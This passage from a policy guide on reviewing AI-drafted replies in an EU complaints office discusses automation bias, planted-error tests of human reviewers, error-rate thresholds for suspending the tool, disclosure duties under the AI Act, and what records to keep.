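If she had approved the draft instead, she should have been able to explain why it was right. Sánchez reports a professional ethicist's recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice without relying on the fact that the system gave it, and should record that justification. This is professional advice and not an experimental finding, but unlike a "checked and correct" tick box, it would have caught the six-month limit, because a handler who had to name the legal provision for the deadline could not have named one.

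### What a second reader should check

A second reader adds most when she doesn't repeat the first reader's work in the same order, because two people who read the same fluent letter are likely to overlook many of the same things. Suppose eight of every hundred drafts contain a material error and each reader catches half of the errors in the drafts she reads. Two faulty letters go out if the readers miss errors independently, but four go out if they miss the same ones, as many as with one reader.

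The superior should therefore start with the complaint and the handler's notes, and read the letter last. She doesn't need to open every source again. Her own checks should include:

- documents in the file that the letter does not mention, especially any that contradict it;
- promises, and whether the office has the power and the staff to keep them;
- the use of discretion, for instance whether a low priority is a good enough reason to close this case;
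- sentences without a link, which the handler may have passed over because there was nothing to open.

She should also choose one deadline or remedy, without telling the handler in advance, and check it against the law herself. In the physiotherapist's case, asking who in the office would obtain the decision within four weeks would have been enough to remove the promise.

Strong evidence on combining human readers with software comes from medicine, though the task is different. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two people. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more frequent. Sánchez suggests that AI may help more when it points to a specific place that a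 clinician can easily inspect than when it gives a finished conclusion. If so, a complaints office would gain more from software that points to a doubtful sentence than from software that marks a whole letter as correct. The trial did not compare two readers with one, so it does not show how much a second human reader adds.

### A second model as checker

A second language model can compare a draft with its sources in seconds. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a model used at the software company Atlassian to check whether comments on programmers' code had any basis in that code. It scored 0.85 on a measure that combines the share of errors it found with the share of its alarms that were justified, and it cost less than one US cent on average. Its assessments matched the developers' preferences 67% of the time.

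Automated checks perform worse when an error takes expertise to recognise. *HalluPeer* (2026), which inserted factual errors into reviews of scientific papers, found that models acting as judges failed on errors that required technical grounding. General verification tools often failed to distinguish unsupported claims from legitimate criticism. In a complaints office, such a tool might keep flagging the handler's own legal assessment because no source contains it word for word.

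A checker that compares each sentence of the physiotherapist's draft with its linked passage would accept the sentences on the six months and the 2003 judgment, because the passages support them. It might well flag the permission to start work and the promise. It could detect the missing answer on compensation only if someone gave it the list of requests. A checker is more useful if it searches the law in force independently, because it then doesn't rely on the passages that caused the first model's errors.

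False alarms also become a problem when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the checker flags 17 of them along with 5% of the sound ones. It raises 66 alarms, of which 49 are false. Because about three in four alarms are false, handlers may start to ignore them. They may also trust the three faulty drafts the checker missed more than they would have without it. Handlers should therefore look more closely at flagged drafts without shortening their review of the rest.

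### Warnings and training

Warnings about AI error are easy to add, and their wording may matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those samples. Students who had read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had no information misclassified 29%. Only the difference between the students told about the 20% error rate and those given no information was statistically significant, and only in the later part of the assisted phase.

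A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes did worse. It helped in the second experiment, but in the third, with 243 participants, people misclassified 32% of the critical samples while the AI was advising them if they had read the warning, and 35% if they had not. People who worked without AI misclassified 4%. An office should therefore replace a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" with a figure from its own tests, for example that 8 of the last 100 drafts contained a material error.

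Even a well-worded notice may lose its effect with repetition. The reminder to verify did well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, but each participant answered only four questions. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and a complaint handler would see it on every draft for years.

The evidence on training is thinner, and even trained physicians followed ChatGPT's wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends more practical exercises, in which clinicians first assess a case independently, look systematically for contradictions and practise with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. This is a proposal, but it suits complaint handling well. A new handler could review the draft reply, with its five errors, to the physiotherapist and then compare her corrections with a colleague's.

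Some organisations require training before staff can use AI drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a large Dutch hospital where clinicians had to complete an online course first. Because every user had taken the course, the study can't show whether it improved how well they checked the drafts.

### Caseload targets and the right to discard a draft

A daily target can leave too little time for this procedure. Suppose a handler needs 15 minutes to read the complaint and the file, 5 for her notes, 14 to check seven claims, 6 for the gaps and the conclusion, and 10 to edit. Each reply then takes 50 minutes, so she can finish nine in a working day of seven and a half hours. If her manager sets a target of fifteen, she has 30 minutes for each. She will probably spend less time reading the file, because nobody can tell from the letter whether she read it.

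Before setting a target, an office should time the full procedure on a few dozen complaints and compare the result with the time it takes to write replies of the same kind unaided. If both take 50 minutes, the software saves no time, and the office can switch off drafting for that kind of letter while keeping the search. Targets should count difficult files as more than one reply. Otherwise, handlers have a reason to spend the same half hour on the longest complaint as on the shortest.

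A trial registration on MedPath, a website about clinical trials, lists time limits, financial incentives for efficiency and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias. The researchers gave these as reasons for running their trial, not as results. Still, a handler plausibly checks the first draft of the day more carefully than the ninth. An office can reduce this risk by scheduling refusals early in the day and limiting how many drafts one person reviews without a break.

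Handlers also need the right to discard a draft without giving reasons. In RisCanvi, the Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, disagreeing takes officials more effort than agreeing, because only changed estimates need validation by a second person. Agudo and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 3.2%, although only 18% of the prisoners the system rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The extra validation may not be the cause of the low rate, but it is unlikely to encourage disagreement.

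Handlers can have the right to discard a draft without explanation and still be asked to justify their replies. A handler has to be able to name the legal basis for a deadline whether she or the software wrote the sentence, so discarding the draft creates no extra paperwork. If the developers want to know why she discarded it, they can offer an optional form or ask a sample of handlers later. Managers should not assess individual staff by how many drafts they discard, because a handler who receives the hardest complaints will rightly discard the most.

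### Losing the skill of writing replies

Handlers who stop writing replies may gradually get worse at judging them. The best evidence for such a loss comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that when 19 experienced doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. They also did not measure whether the loss lasted.

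People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, the researchers switched off the AI and had everyone continue alone. Participants who had received its advice without a warning then misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Those who had read the warning misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6%. A handler who has read the incorrect "six months" in many drafts could likewise start to write it herself, and her provisional view would then match the software's error.

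Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, advise policymakers to keep the capacity to work without the model. They warn that skills can weaken in institutions as well as in individuals, and that an institution can come to depend on a supplier whose terms may change without notice. In a complaints office, the superiors who now check refusals learned the work by writing them, but their successors may never have written one without a model's draft.

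An office could have each handler write one reply in five without an AI draft. The computer would choose these complaints at random so that handlers do not get only the easy ones. The exact share is a matter of judgement, and the office would lose whatever time the drafts would have saved on those letters. New staff need more practice, so for their first six months they could write every reply themselves before opening the software's version to look for its errors and for points they had missed.

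## Measuring whether the review works

An office can follow a careful procedure and still send many faulty letters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers it unlikely that human involvement alone will prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. An office therefore has to measure how well its review works.

### The residual error rate

If f is the share of drafts with a material error and d is the detection rate, the residual error rate is:

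r = f × (1 − d) + a

The last term, a, is the share of letters that would have been right if the reviewer had not added an error.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a material error and handlers catch a third of them, roughly the rate among the physicians who reviewed patient messages. If the handlers add no errors, about 67 faulty letters go out. To reduce that to 20, they would have to catch 80% of the errors. If they also introduce errors into five correct letters, for instance by changing "three months" to "four months", they would have to catch 85% to reach the same total. The office figures here and in the calculations below are invented.

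The office could also reach 20 by improving the software until only 30 drafts in 1,000 are faulty, provided that handlers still catch a third. They might catch a smaller share, because people searching medical images and baggage scans miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect that Cymek (2024) describes as well documented in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. If the same happens with letters, some of the benefit of better software is lost, and the office has to measure the detection rate again after every improvement.

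Whether 67 faulty letters is too many depends on how many the office sends without the software. If handlers writing unaided send 50 per 1,000, the software adds 17, but if they send 80, it prevents 13. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, recommends that an independent auditor examine finished work produced with and without AI, without knowing which is which. An office that has handlers write a random one in five replies without an AI draft, to keep up their skills, already has the letters for this comparison.

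A small office may not have enough letters to detect a slight rise in errors. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 6.7%, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000 letters drafted with the software and 3,000 drafted without it. About 430 of each would be enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, so a small office can find out whether the software has doubled its errors.

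### Re-examining letters already sent

In a blind re-examination, an experienced official works out the answer from the complaint and the file before reading the letter. Someone else first removes the handler's name and any sign of whether the software wrote a draft. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. Britain's Department for Education expects its drafting tool to handle about 800 queries a month, so a 10% sample would be about 80 letters a month.

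If five of those 80 letters contain a material error, the rate is about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval is 3% to 14%. After a year, with 64 faulty letters out of 960, the interval narrows to between 5% and 8%. Monthly results are therefore useful mainly as a warning, and the office should judge the process by the yearly figure.

The official who re-examines letters will also miss some errors. As Lijo points out, an auditor who misses the same share of errors in assisted and unaided letters will understate the difference between the two groups but cannot create one. The comparison is therefore more reliable than either group's error rate alone.

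Re-examination can also produce a rough detection rate. If handlers corrected material errors in 33 of 1,000 drafts and an estimated 67 more went out with such errors uncorrected, handlers caught 33 out of 100. This calculation requires someone to separate material corrections from changes of style. GovInsider suggests counting how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft, which would be a good start. The method uses errors the software actually makes, but it is slow, and it overstates the detection rate because it doesn't count errors that both the handler and the auditor missed.

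Complaints about replies are another source of evidence. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), advises organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. A rise in successful objections is a good reason to look closer. A low number is only weak evidence that the review works, because complainants may never learn that a letter was wrong. The office should count cases where its letter was wrong separately from cases where the complainant merely disliked the answer.

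### Planting errors

An office can measure its detection rate faster by deliberately putting errors into drafts and counting how many its handlers correct. The Dutch authority and *Human review*, part of the British ICO's guidance on auditing AI, both recommend this and call it mystery shopping. The EDPS includes regular "red team" anomalies in its checklist and suggests reporting the error detection rate to management as a performance indicator.

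Airports have long used a similar method. Software adds images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of the bags that security officers screen. When an officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the X-ray again without it. EU rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 officers at one European airport.

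Officers who found more of the projected items were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real items. But they found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and officers may also come to recognise images they have seen before. A complaints office should expect the same bias. The share of planted errors its reviewers catch will show fairly well whether review is improving, but may overstate the share of real errors they catch.

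#### Choosing the errors

Planted errors can easily be too simple. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers. The first set was so basic that AI models found the errors at once, and the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make good ones. In the reply to the physiotherapist, almost any handler would notice a deadline of thirty months. A harder test would keep the deadline at three months but count it from the authority's confirmation, or remove the sentence about her right to appeal.

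*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had each paper reviewed in three faulty copies and a clean one, which showed how often a reviewer objected to something correct. An office should likewise mix correct drafts into the test, because only those show how often handlers add errors. The researchers also warn that planted errors may not occur in the same proportions as natural ones. An office can reduce this problem by planting copies of the errors that its re-examination found in its own letters, one per draft.

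#### Keeping the errors out of the post

A test is safest in a system that cannot send anything. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Johns Hopkins University. It runs behind the institution's firewall, separate from the live patient records, and the team used it to try out AI tasks, including drafting, on a collection of 6,941 real messages. A complaints office could load such a system with completed complaints and faulty drafts. However, handlers would know they were taking a test and would probably read more carefully than usual.

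To test ordinary work, the office has to put the test drafts into the normal queue. They should answer invented complaints or altered copies of completed ones, never a complaint that somebody is waiting on. The dispatch system should automatically block any letter with a test number. Once the handler has approved or corrected the draft, she should see the planted error and the right answer. The EDPS limits such exercises to situations where they neither harm individuals nor impair the operators' performance.

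#### How many tests are enough

If handlers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. The office knows that its review is poor, but not whether it misses three quarters of errors or less than half. If handlers caught 120 of 300, the interval would run from 35% to 46%. The office would need about 95 planted errors before a training course and 95 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%.

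A perfect score also leaves some doubt about the miss rate. Handlers who missed 5% of errors would still pass all 60 tests about once in 22 attempts. Sixty successes therefore rule out a miss rate much above 5%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not one of 3% or 4%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the highest miss rate consistent with the result at that confidence level.

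Scores for individual handlers require far more tests. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected items each officer had to see in half a year before the scores mostly reflected real differences between officers. A reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable as a first indication, required between 93 and 189 items, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend if a score has consequences for the officer, required an average of 214. A complaint handler who reviews nine letters a day, 3% of them planted, would need more than three years to see 214 planted letters. The number required would differ for letters, but an office should report results for teams and not rank its staff.

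Ranking could also make the review worse. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly. It describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and where they rarely departed from the algorithm's result for fear of punishment. Handlers should know that the office plants errors and why, but not which drafts contain them.

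### What a second reader adds

If two readers each catch a third of the faulty drafts and their mistakes are independent, both miss four ninths of them (2/3 × 2/3), so together they catch five ninths, or about 56%. Of the 100 faulty drafts in the earlier example, 44 would still go out. To catch 80% between them, each reader would have to catch about 55%.

Two readers catch fewer errors together when they share blind spots. Suppose half of the errors are wrong dates, of which each reader catches two thirds, and the other half are omissions that neither ever notices. Each reader still catches a third of all errors, but together they catch only 44%. The office cannot get the true figure by multiplying the readers' overall miss rates, so it should send drafts with planted errors through both levels of approval and count the errors that remain.

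Readers may also put in less effort because somebody else is checking. Cymek tested this by having people search simulated breast scans for rare targets, alone or in pairs. When the second person in a pair could see what the first had marked, she searched for a significantly shorter time than the first. When the marks were hidden from her, neither made less effort than someone working alone. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments. Cymek also cites a study closer to letter writing, in which people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had checked it first.

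Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, but a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Many of the reviewed studies did not establish whether the second check was independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a recorded double check can be anything from a separate verification to a confirmation of what a colleague has just said.

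Staff may also skip most of the check. In the study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted errors in a simulated hospital room. Only 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, and the median participant completed one of the seven items in the double check. A complaints office that requires two signatures could find similar omissions if it measured how much of the check staff complete.

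The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects and that they follow a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. For a refusal, the superior would form her own view from the file before seeing the handler's. This takes longer than reading the handler's notes first, so an office may have to reserve it for refusals and binding decisions.

### When checking uses up the time saved

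Suppose a draft contains 12 claims that each take three minutes to check, and the handler needs eight minutes to read the complaint and the draft. Review takes 12 × 3 + 8 = 44 minutes. If she can write the same letter unaided in 45 minutes, the software saves one minute. If one draft in ten is so bad that she has to start again, the rewriting adds an average of four and a half minutes per letter, and the software no longer saves any time. In such an office, the Ombudsman's doubt that staff can save time while monitoring a system properly would be justified.

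A better model would make little difference, since the 12 claims would still need checking. Lijo shows the limit with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, so even a perfect model that worked instantly could make the reviewed work at most about 3.7 times as fast. Links that open at the exact passage would help more. If they cut checking to two minutes per claim, the letter in the example would take 32 minutes.

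#### Checking by risk

The usual way to save time is to check the riskiest claims fully and only read the rest. Suppose four of the 12 claims concern deadlines, rights or remedies and take three minutes each, while the other eight take half a minute each. With eight minutes of reading, the review takes 24 minutes, compared with 44 if every claim is checked fully.

The shorter review lets more faulty letters through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each and a full check catches 80% of the errors, so that 20 faulty letters go out. If 80 of the errors are in the risky claims, the shorter review misses 16 of those, the same as a full check would. But if quick reading catches only 30% of the other 20 errors, it misses 14. In total, 30 faulty letters go out, ten more than with the full check.

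Lijo weighs this by dividing the minutes saved per letter by the extra share of faulty letters, here 20 / 0.01 = 2,000. The shorter review saves time overall if each additional faulty letter takes less than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to put right. In a real experiment that Lijo re-analysed, consultants with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it saved 11.5 minutes on a task the model handled badly, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 saved them time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

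The calculation is fair for errors that take up the office's time, but it can't determine how much harm a complainant should have to bear. If the physiotherapist loses her right to sue because of a wrong sentence, the office may spend no time on the error, and its figures will show a saving. Claims that could make someone lose a right or miss a deadline should get the full check whatever the result of the calculation. The office should also check a random sample of the other claims in full, or it won't know what the shorter review misses.

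Some offices will want to stop checking certain letters altogether. Lijo applies the rule of three here as well. If an office would accept one faulty letter in 200 without review, an auditor first needs to check about 600 drafts of that type and find no material errors. If even one draft is faulty, the office has to check more.

### When to suspend the tool

An office should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the drafts, because afterwards it can easily find a reason to wait for another month of data. It has to set the thresholds for stopping itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight under the AI Act as an unsolved problem. The ICO expects organisations to document their own sampling method, target accuracy and tolerance.

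**Thresholds for a medium-sized office (invented figures, to be replaced by the office's own)**

| Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-examination of 80 letters a month, with 5% errors tolerated | 9 or more letters with a material error | Suspend drafting for the types of letter affected |
| 30 planted errors a quarter, with a target of 80% caught | 19 or fewer caught | Have a second official check every letter until a new test meets the target |
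| Successful objections per 100 replies | Higher for assisted than for unaided letters in two successive quarters | Re-examine a larger sample |
| A letter that made somebody lose a right or miss a deadline | One case | Suspend drafting for that type of letter the same day and find the cause |
| A new language model or a changed search collection | Any change | Repeat the tests before general use |

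The first two thresholds allow for chance variation. If the true error rate is 5%, a monthly sample of 80 letters will contain nine or more faulty ones in only about 2% of months. If the rate has doubled to 10%, this will happen in about 41% of months, so the office would typically need two or three months to notice. With a stricter threshold, the office would notice sooner but have more false alarms. In the planted-error test, handlers who normally catch 80% of errors would fail about 3% of the time, while those who normally catch only half would fail about 95% of the time.

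Handlers also need to know the current error rate after a change of model. Lijo tested the effect of giving a reviewer the wrong error rate, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the result may not apply to people. It checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures remained. When they gave 3%, the model looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. An office that keeps quoting last year's good results could encourage its handlers to check less too.

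Someone must have the power to act when a threshold is crossed. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. In a complaints office, a handler who finds the same wrong deadline in three drafts should be able to stop the system from drafting that kind of letter without waiting for the next monthly sample. The search can stay on if it did not cause the error.

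The ICO also suggests agreeing on a fall-back and on how long it should last while developers repair the system. For a complaints office, the fall-back is writing letters without the software, which requires enough staff who can still do it. If the software saves 20 minutes on each of 800 letters a month, suspending it adds about 267 hours of work a month, nearly two full-time posts. An office that has already cut those posts will find it very hard to switch the software off.

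## Telling complainants, keeping records and correcting mistakes

The physiotherapist can't tell from the Commission's letter whether an official wrote it or approved an AI draft. EU law mostly lets the office decide whether to tell her. The office also has to decide what records to keep in case she later questions the letter, and how to correct it if she is right.

### Whether the letter should mention AI

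Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, suggested in her *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* that the Commission consider telling people when AI had helped to prepare a reply to them and what kind of help it gave, such as research or drafting. This detail would help anyone checking the letter. If the software only searched for the law, an adviser might look for a provision it missed. If it also wrote the text, the adviser should check that the letter answers every point in the complaint.

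The Commission's answers to the European Ombudsman mostly concerned the handler's control of the text and ability to trace its sources, but the complainant sees only the finished letter. The Commission also mentioned several ways of informing the public about its AI tools, though it decides what to publish according to a system's "maturity status". It promised a mechanism for inquiries and feedback about the tools, which is of little use to a complainant who doesn't know that one of them was used in drafting the letter she received.

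In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, complained to the Ombudsman that the European Commission had used ChatGPT without disclosing it. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission's reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document and name the tool, even if staff have assessed the output. A Commission spokesperson replied that staff have clear guidelines and an in-house GPT tool, and that "there is always human oversight".

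One link is weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote the answer, because an official may have used it only to find a web page. The Commission's reply doesn't address Shrishak's objection either, because he wants disclosure even where there is oversight. But his rule is probably too broad for complaint letters. If an office also put the notice on letters in which software only corrected a comma, readers couldn't use it to identify those in which software proposed the deadline. A better rule would require a notice when AI searched for the law, summarised the file or wrote any of the substance.

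The Ombudsman's own office uses a general notice on its website. There, the European Ombudsman lists the tasks for which staff may use AI and explains that every online complaint automatically goes through the Commission's translation software. A general notice is easy to keep up to date, and people can read it before they complain. It can't tell a particular complainant whether a language model summarised her attachments. An office could publish a general notice and also add a few sentences to the letters concerned:

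> We used AI software to search for the relevant law and write a first draft of this letter. The official named below read your file, checked the deadlines and remedies against the law, and approved the text. If you think we have made a mistake, you can ask an official who has not worked on your case to review it.

The second sentence is a statement of fact about the review, so the office needs records that support it. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would be a poor substitute because it would leave the checking to the complainant.

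### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

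Suppose a benefits agency uses a high-risk tool to draft its ruling on a man's appeal against a refusal of sickness benefit. Once the duties for listed systems apply, the agency has to tell him about the tool even if he doesn't ask. If he then asks for an explanation, the agency would have to describe what the tool did and why the official agreed with it. It might explain, for instance, that the tool compared his medical reports with the conditions for the benefit and proposed a refusal. Saying only that an official made the decision will not be enough. The agency cannot reliably give a full explanation if it has kept only the final letter.

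CHAI probably falls outside the high-risk list, so neither article is likely to help the physiotherapist. Article 50 applies more widely but covers different situations. It requires that people be able to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a complaints website. A complainant who receives a letter that an official has approved and sent is not interacting directly with the software, but she would be if it answered her follow-up emails by itself.

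Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. An individual letter to the physiotherapist is not published, but a standard answer on the Commission's website about late recognition of diplomas could qualify. Even then, the Act makes an exception for text that has had human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Human review is as uncertain a safeguard here as in the rest of the process, so an office that relies on the exception should be able to name the reviewer and show what she checked.

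The case for a notice in ordinary complaint letters therefore rests on good administration. O'Reilly acknowledged that the duties she cited apply to high-risk systems and proposed a corresponding practice for tools such as CHAI.

### How recipients respond

Officials may fear that people will trust a letter less if they know software helped to write it. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, studied a related question with 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China. The study used short scenarios based on real exchanges, covering service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. The AI modified messages, for instance to make them clearer or more polite.

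Citizens found the government's replies more trustworthy and empathetic when AI had modified them. Civil servants found AI-modified messages from citizens clearer, more respectful and easier to deal with. The effect on how well messages conveyed urgency and emotion was inconsistent. These findings partly address the doubts of British research participants about whether AI could write a letter with enough empathy, although a real grievance is harder to reply to well than a survey scenario.

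Higher trust is ambiguous evidence of the quality of an office's letters, because the participants rated how the messages came across. A courteous letter that wrongly gives a six-month deadline may well earn more trust than a clumsy one that gives the correct three months, and the recipient is then more likely to rely on the mistake. In addition, the AI in the study was used to improve existing text, which is closer to polishing than to drafting a legal answer.

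The findings on civil servants matter for incoming complaints. Zhang and Nie warn that standardised messages may lose authentic signs of urgency or grievance. If a parent asks a chatbot to make her complaint more polite, the text may be easier to process, but her child's fear of a teacher may no longer stand out.

The study doesn't separate the effect of AI editing from the effect of telling people about it, so it doesn't show how an office should word its notice. To find out, the office could send every recipient a notice in one of two wordings, chosen at random, and compare how many people in each group ask for a re-examination. It could also telephone a small sample to ask whether they understood their deadline. It would need about 550 letters with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between request rates of 4% and 8%.

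### When somebody suspects that AI did the work

A Polish company's complaint about EU innovation funding shows how hard it is to establish afterwards how AI was used. The company applied unsuccessfully to a funding round that closed in November 2023, and suspected that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had used AI to prepare their reviews. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA), which runs the programme, asked the experts. Some acknowledged using AI, but only to edit their reviews and research background information.

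The company still thought that this might have made the assessment unfair. It also feared that experts had put its confidential business information into an outside chatbot, and asked for compensation. Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor as European Ombudsman, responded in an opening letter of 4 February 2026, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*. She considered the agency's explanation of its assessment clear and reasonable. She did not pursue the complaint about the assessment, the alleged disclosure or the claim for compensation, but she opened an inquiry into the rules on experts' use of AI and how open the agency was about it.

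Anjinho gave the agency two weeks to hand over its exchanges with the experts about AI and its internal papers on the company's concerns. She also asked whether experts had to disclose their use of AI, and whether the agency ever checked this when no one had complained. Such exchanges record what experts say they did, but an expert who asked a chatbot whether the product was really new may sincerely remember this as background research. Only the prompt would show that the expert had asked the chatbot to judge the product.

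The inquiry ended in the autumn. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, a list of the office's cases, the Commission had recently specified that experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document their use. Anjinho welcomed this but found it "not optimal" that EU bodies would see the documentation only after a complaint. She suggested that the Commission explore ways for experts to supply it proactively. The headline of her announcement, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), emphasizes recording.

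"Ancillary" is too vague a word for a record of AI use. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), from the European Research Council, which funds scientific research, is more specific. The council's reviewers may use AI to polish their language or search for information on a topic. They may not use it to judge a proposal's novelty or to summarise a proposal so that they can avoid reading it in full, even if the model runs on their own computer and sends no data elsewhere. A complaints office should also record the specific task, such as "summarised the attachments", instead of "AI support".

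On 3 December 2026 Anjinho opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles infringement complaints (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026). The Commission designed CHAI for these complaints.

### What to record

Most of the records in the table can be saved automatically when the handler approves the letter. She only has to write the note and list the sources she checked.

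**A minimum record for each AI-assisted reply**

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and any documents given to the model | Whether the software had the whole complaint | Whether the handler read the rest |
| The retrieved passages and the version of the collection | Whether an error began in the search or in the writing | Whether the handler opened them |
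| The model's version and its first draft | What the software proposed | Why the handler agreed |
| The handler's note, with the time she saved it | Her view before she saw the draft | How thoroughly she had read the file |
| The changes between the first draft and the letter | Which errors she corrected | Which errors she overlooked |
| The source she checked for each deadline, right and remedy | The legal basis of the main claims | Whether something is missing |
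| The names of the handler and approver, and the time each spent | Who is responsible, and whether the review was long enough to be possible | What they did in that time |

It is easier to show from these records that a review was inadequate than that it was thorough. A handler who had the draft open for four minutes and never opened the 90-page file did not do a proper review. If she had both open for 50 minutes, she may have read them closely or been away from her desk. The office should also time drafting and review separately, so that nobody mistakes a quick draft for a quick review.

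The most convincing record is often a short line in the handler's own words, such as "Decision due 16 June, Article 51(2), complete file received 16 March, checked in EUR-Lex". It takes less than a minute to write, another official can verify it, and someone who had only skimmed the draft would struggle to produce it.

Offices should keep records of rejected drafts as well. Otherwise, the archive contains only approved drafts, and nobody can later show that handlers were free to discard drafts and did so.

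### Data protection, retention and access

Each of these records creates another copy of personal data. The prompt in the physiotherapist's case may contain her name, the clinic's job offer and perhaps a medical certificate from the attachments. The time spent on a letter is personal data about the handler. An office can limit the copies by storing one record with the case file and linking to documents already there, and it can restrict access to people who need it to handle or audit the case.

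The European Ombudsman, describing its pilot with GPT@EC, the Commission's chat system, says that the system encrypts the content of prompts immediately, logs access to the encryption keys and keeps users' interactions for 90 days. That may be long enough to investigate a security incident, but it is too short for a dispute over a letter. People have two years from the day they became aware of the facts to complain to the Ombudsman, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. If a physiotherapist learns after six months that the letter she received was wrong, she still has two years to complain, but the record of the interaction would already be gone.

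The office should therefore copy the review record to the case file when it sends the letter, and let the technical log expire as usual. It can then keep the record for as long as the file, provided that this covers the time for complaints and any open inquiry. Keeping every prompt forever would be hard to justify, especially prompts from experiments that never led to a letter.

People can also ask to see their own data. Under its GPT@EC record, the Ombudsman's office answers such requests within a month, and people can have inaccurate data corrected. But if the first draft falsely stated that the physiotherapist never sent in a document, and the handler removed the sentence, deleting it from the archived draft as well would destroy the evidence that the software made the mistake and the handler caught it. It is better to attach a note to the archived draft that the statement is false, and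 to keep the draft out of the search collection.

Requests for public access to documents raise a different problem, because automatic deletion continues while officials consider their answer. Suppose a language model writes a draft on 1 June 2026 and the system deletes its log after 90 days, on 30 August. If the Commission registers a journalist's request on 20 August, it has until 10 September to answer, but the log will already have been deleted by then.

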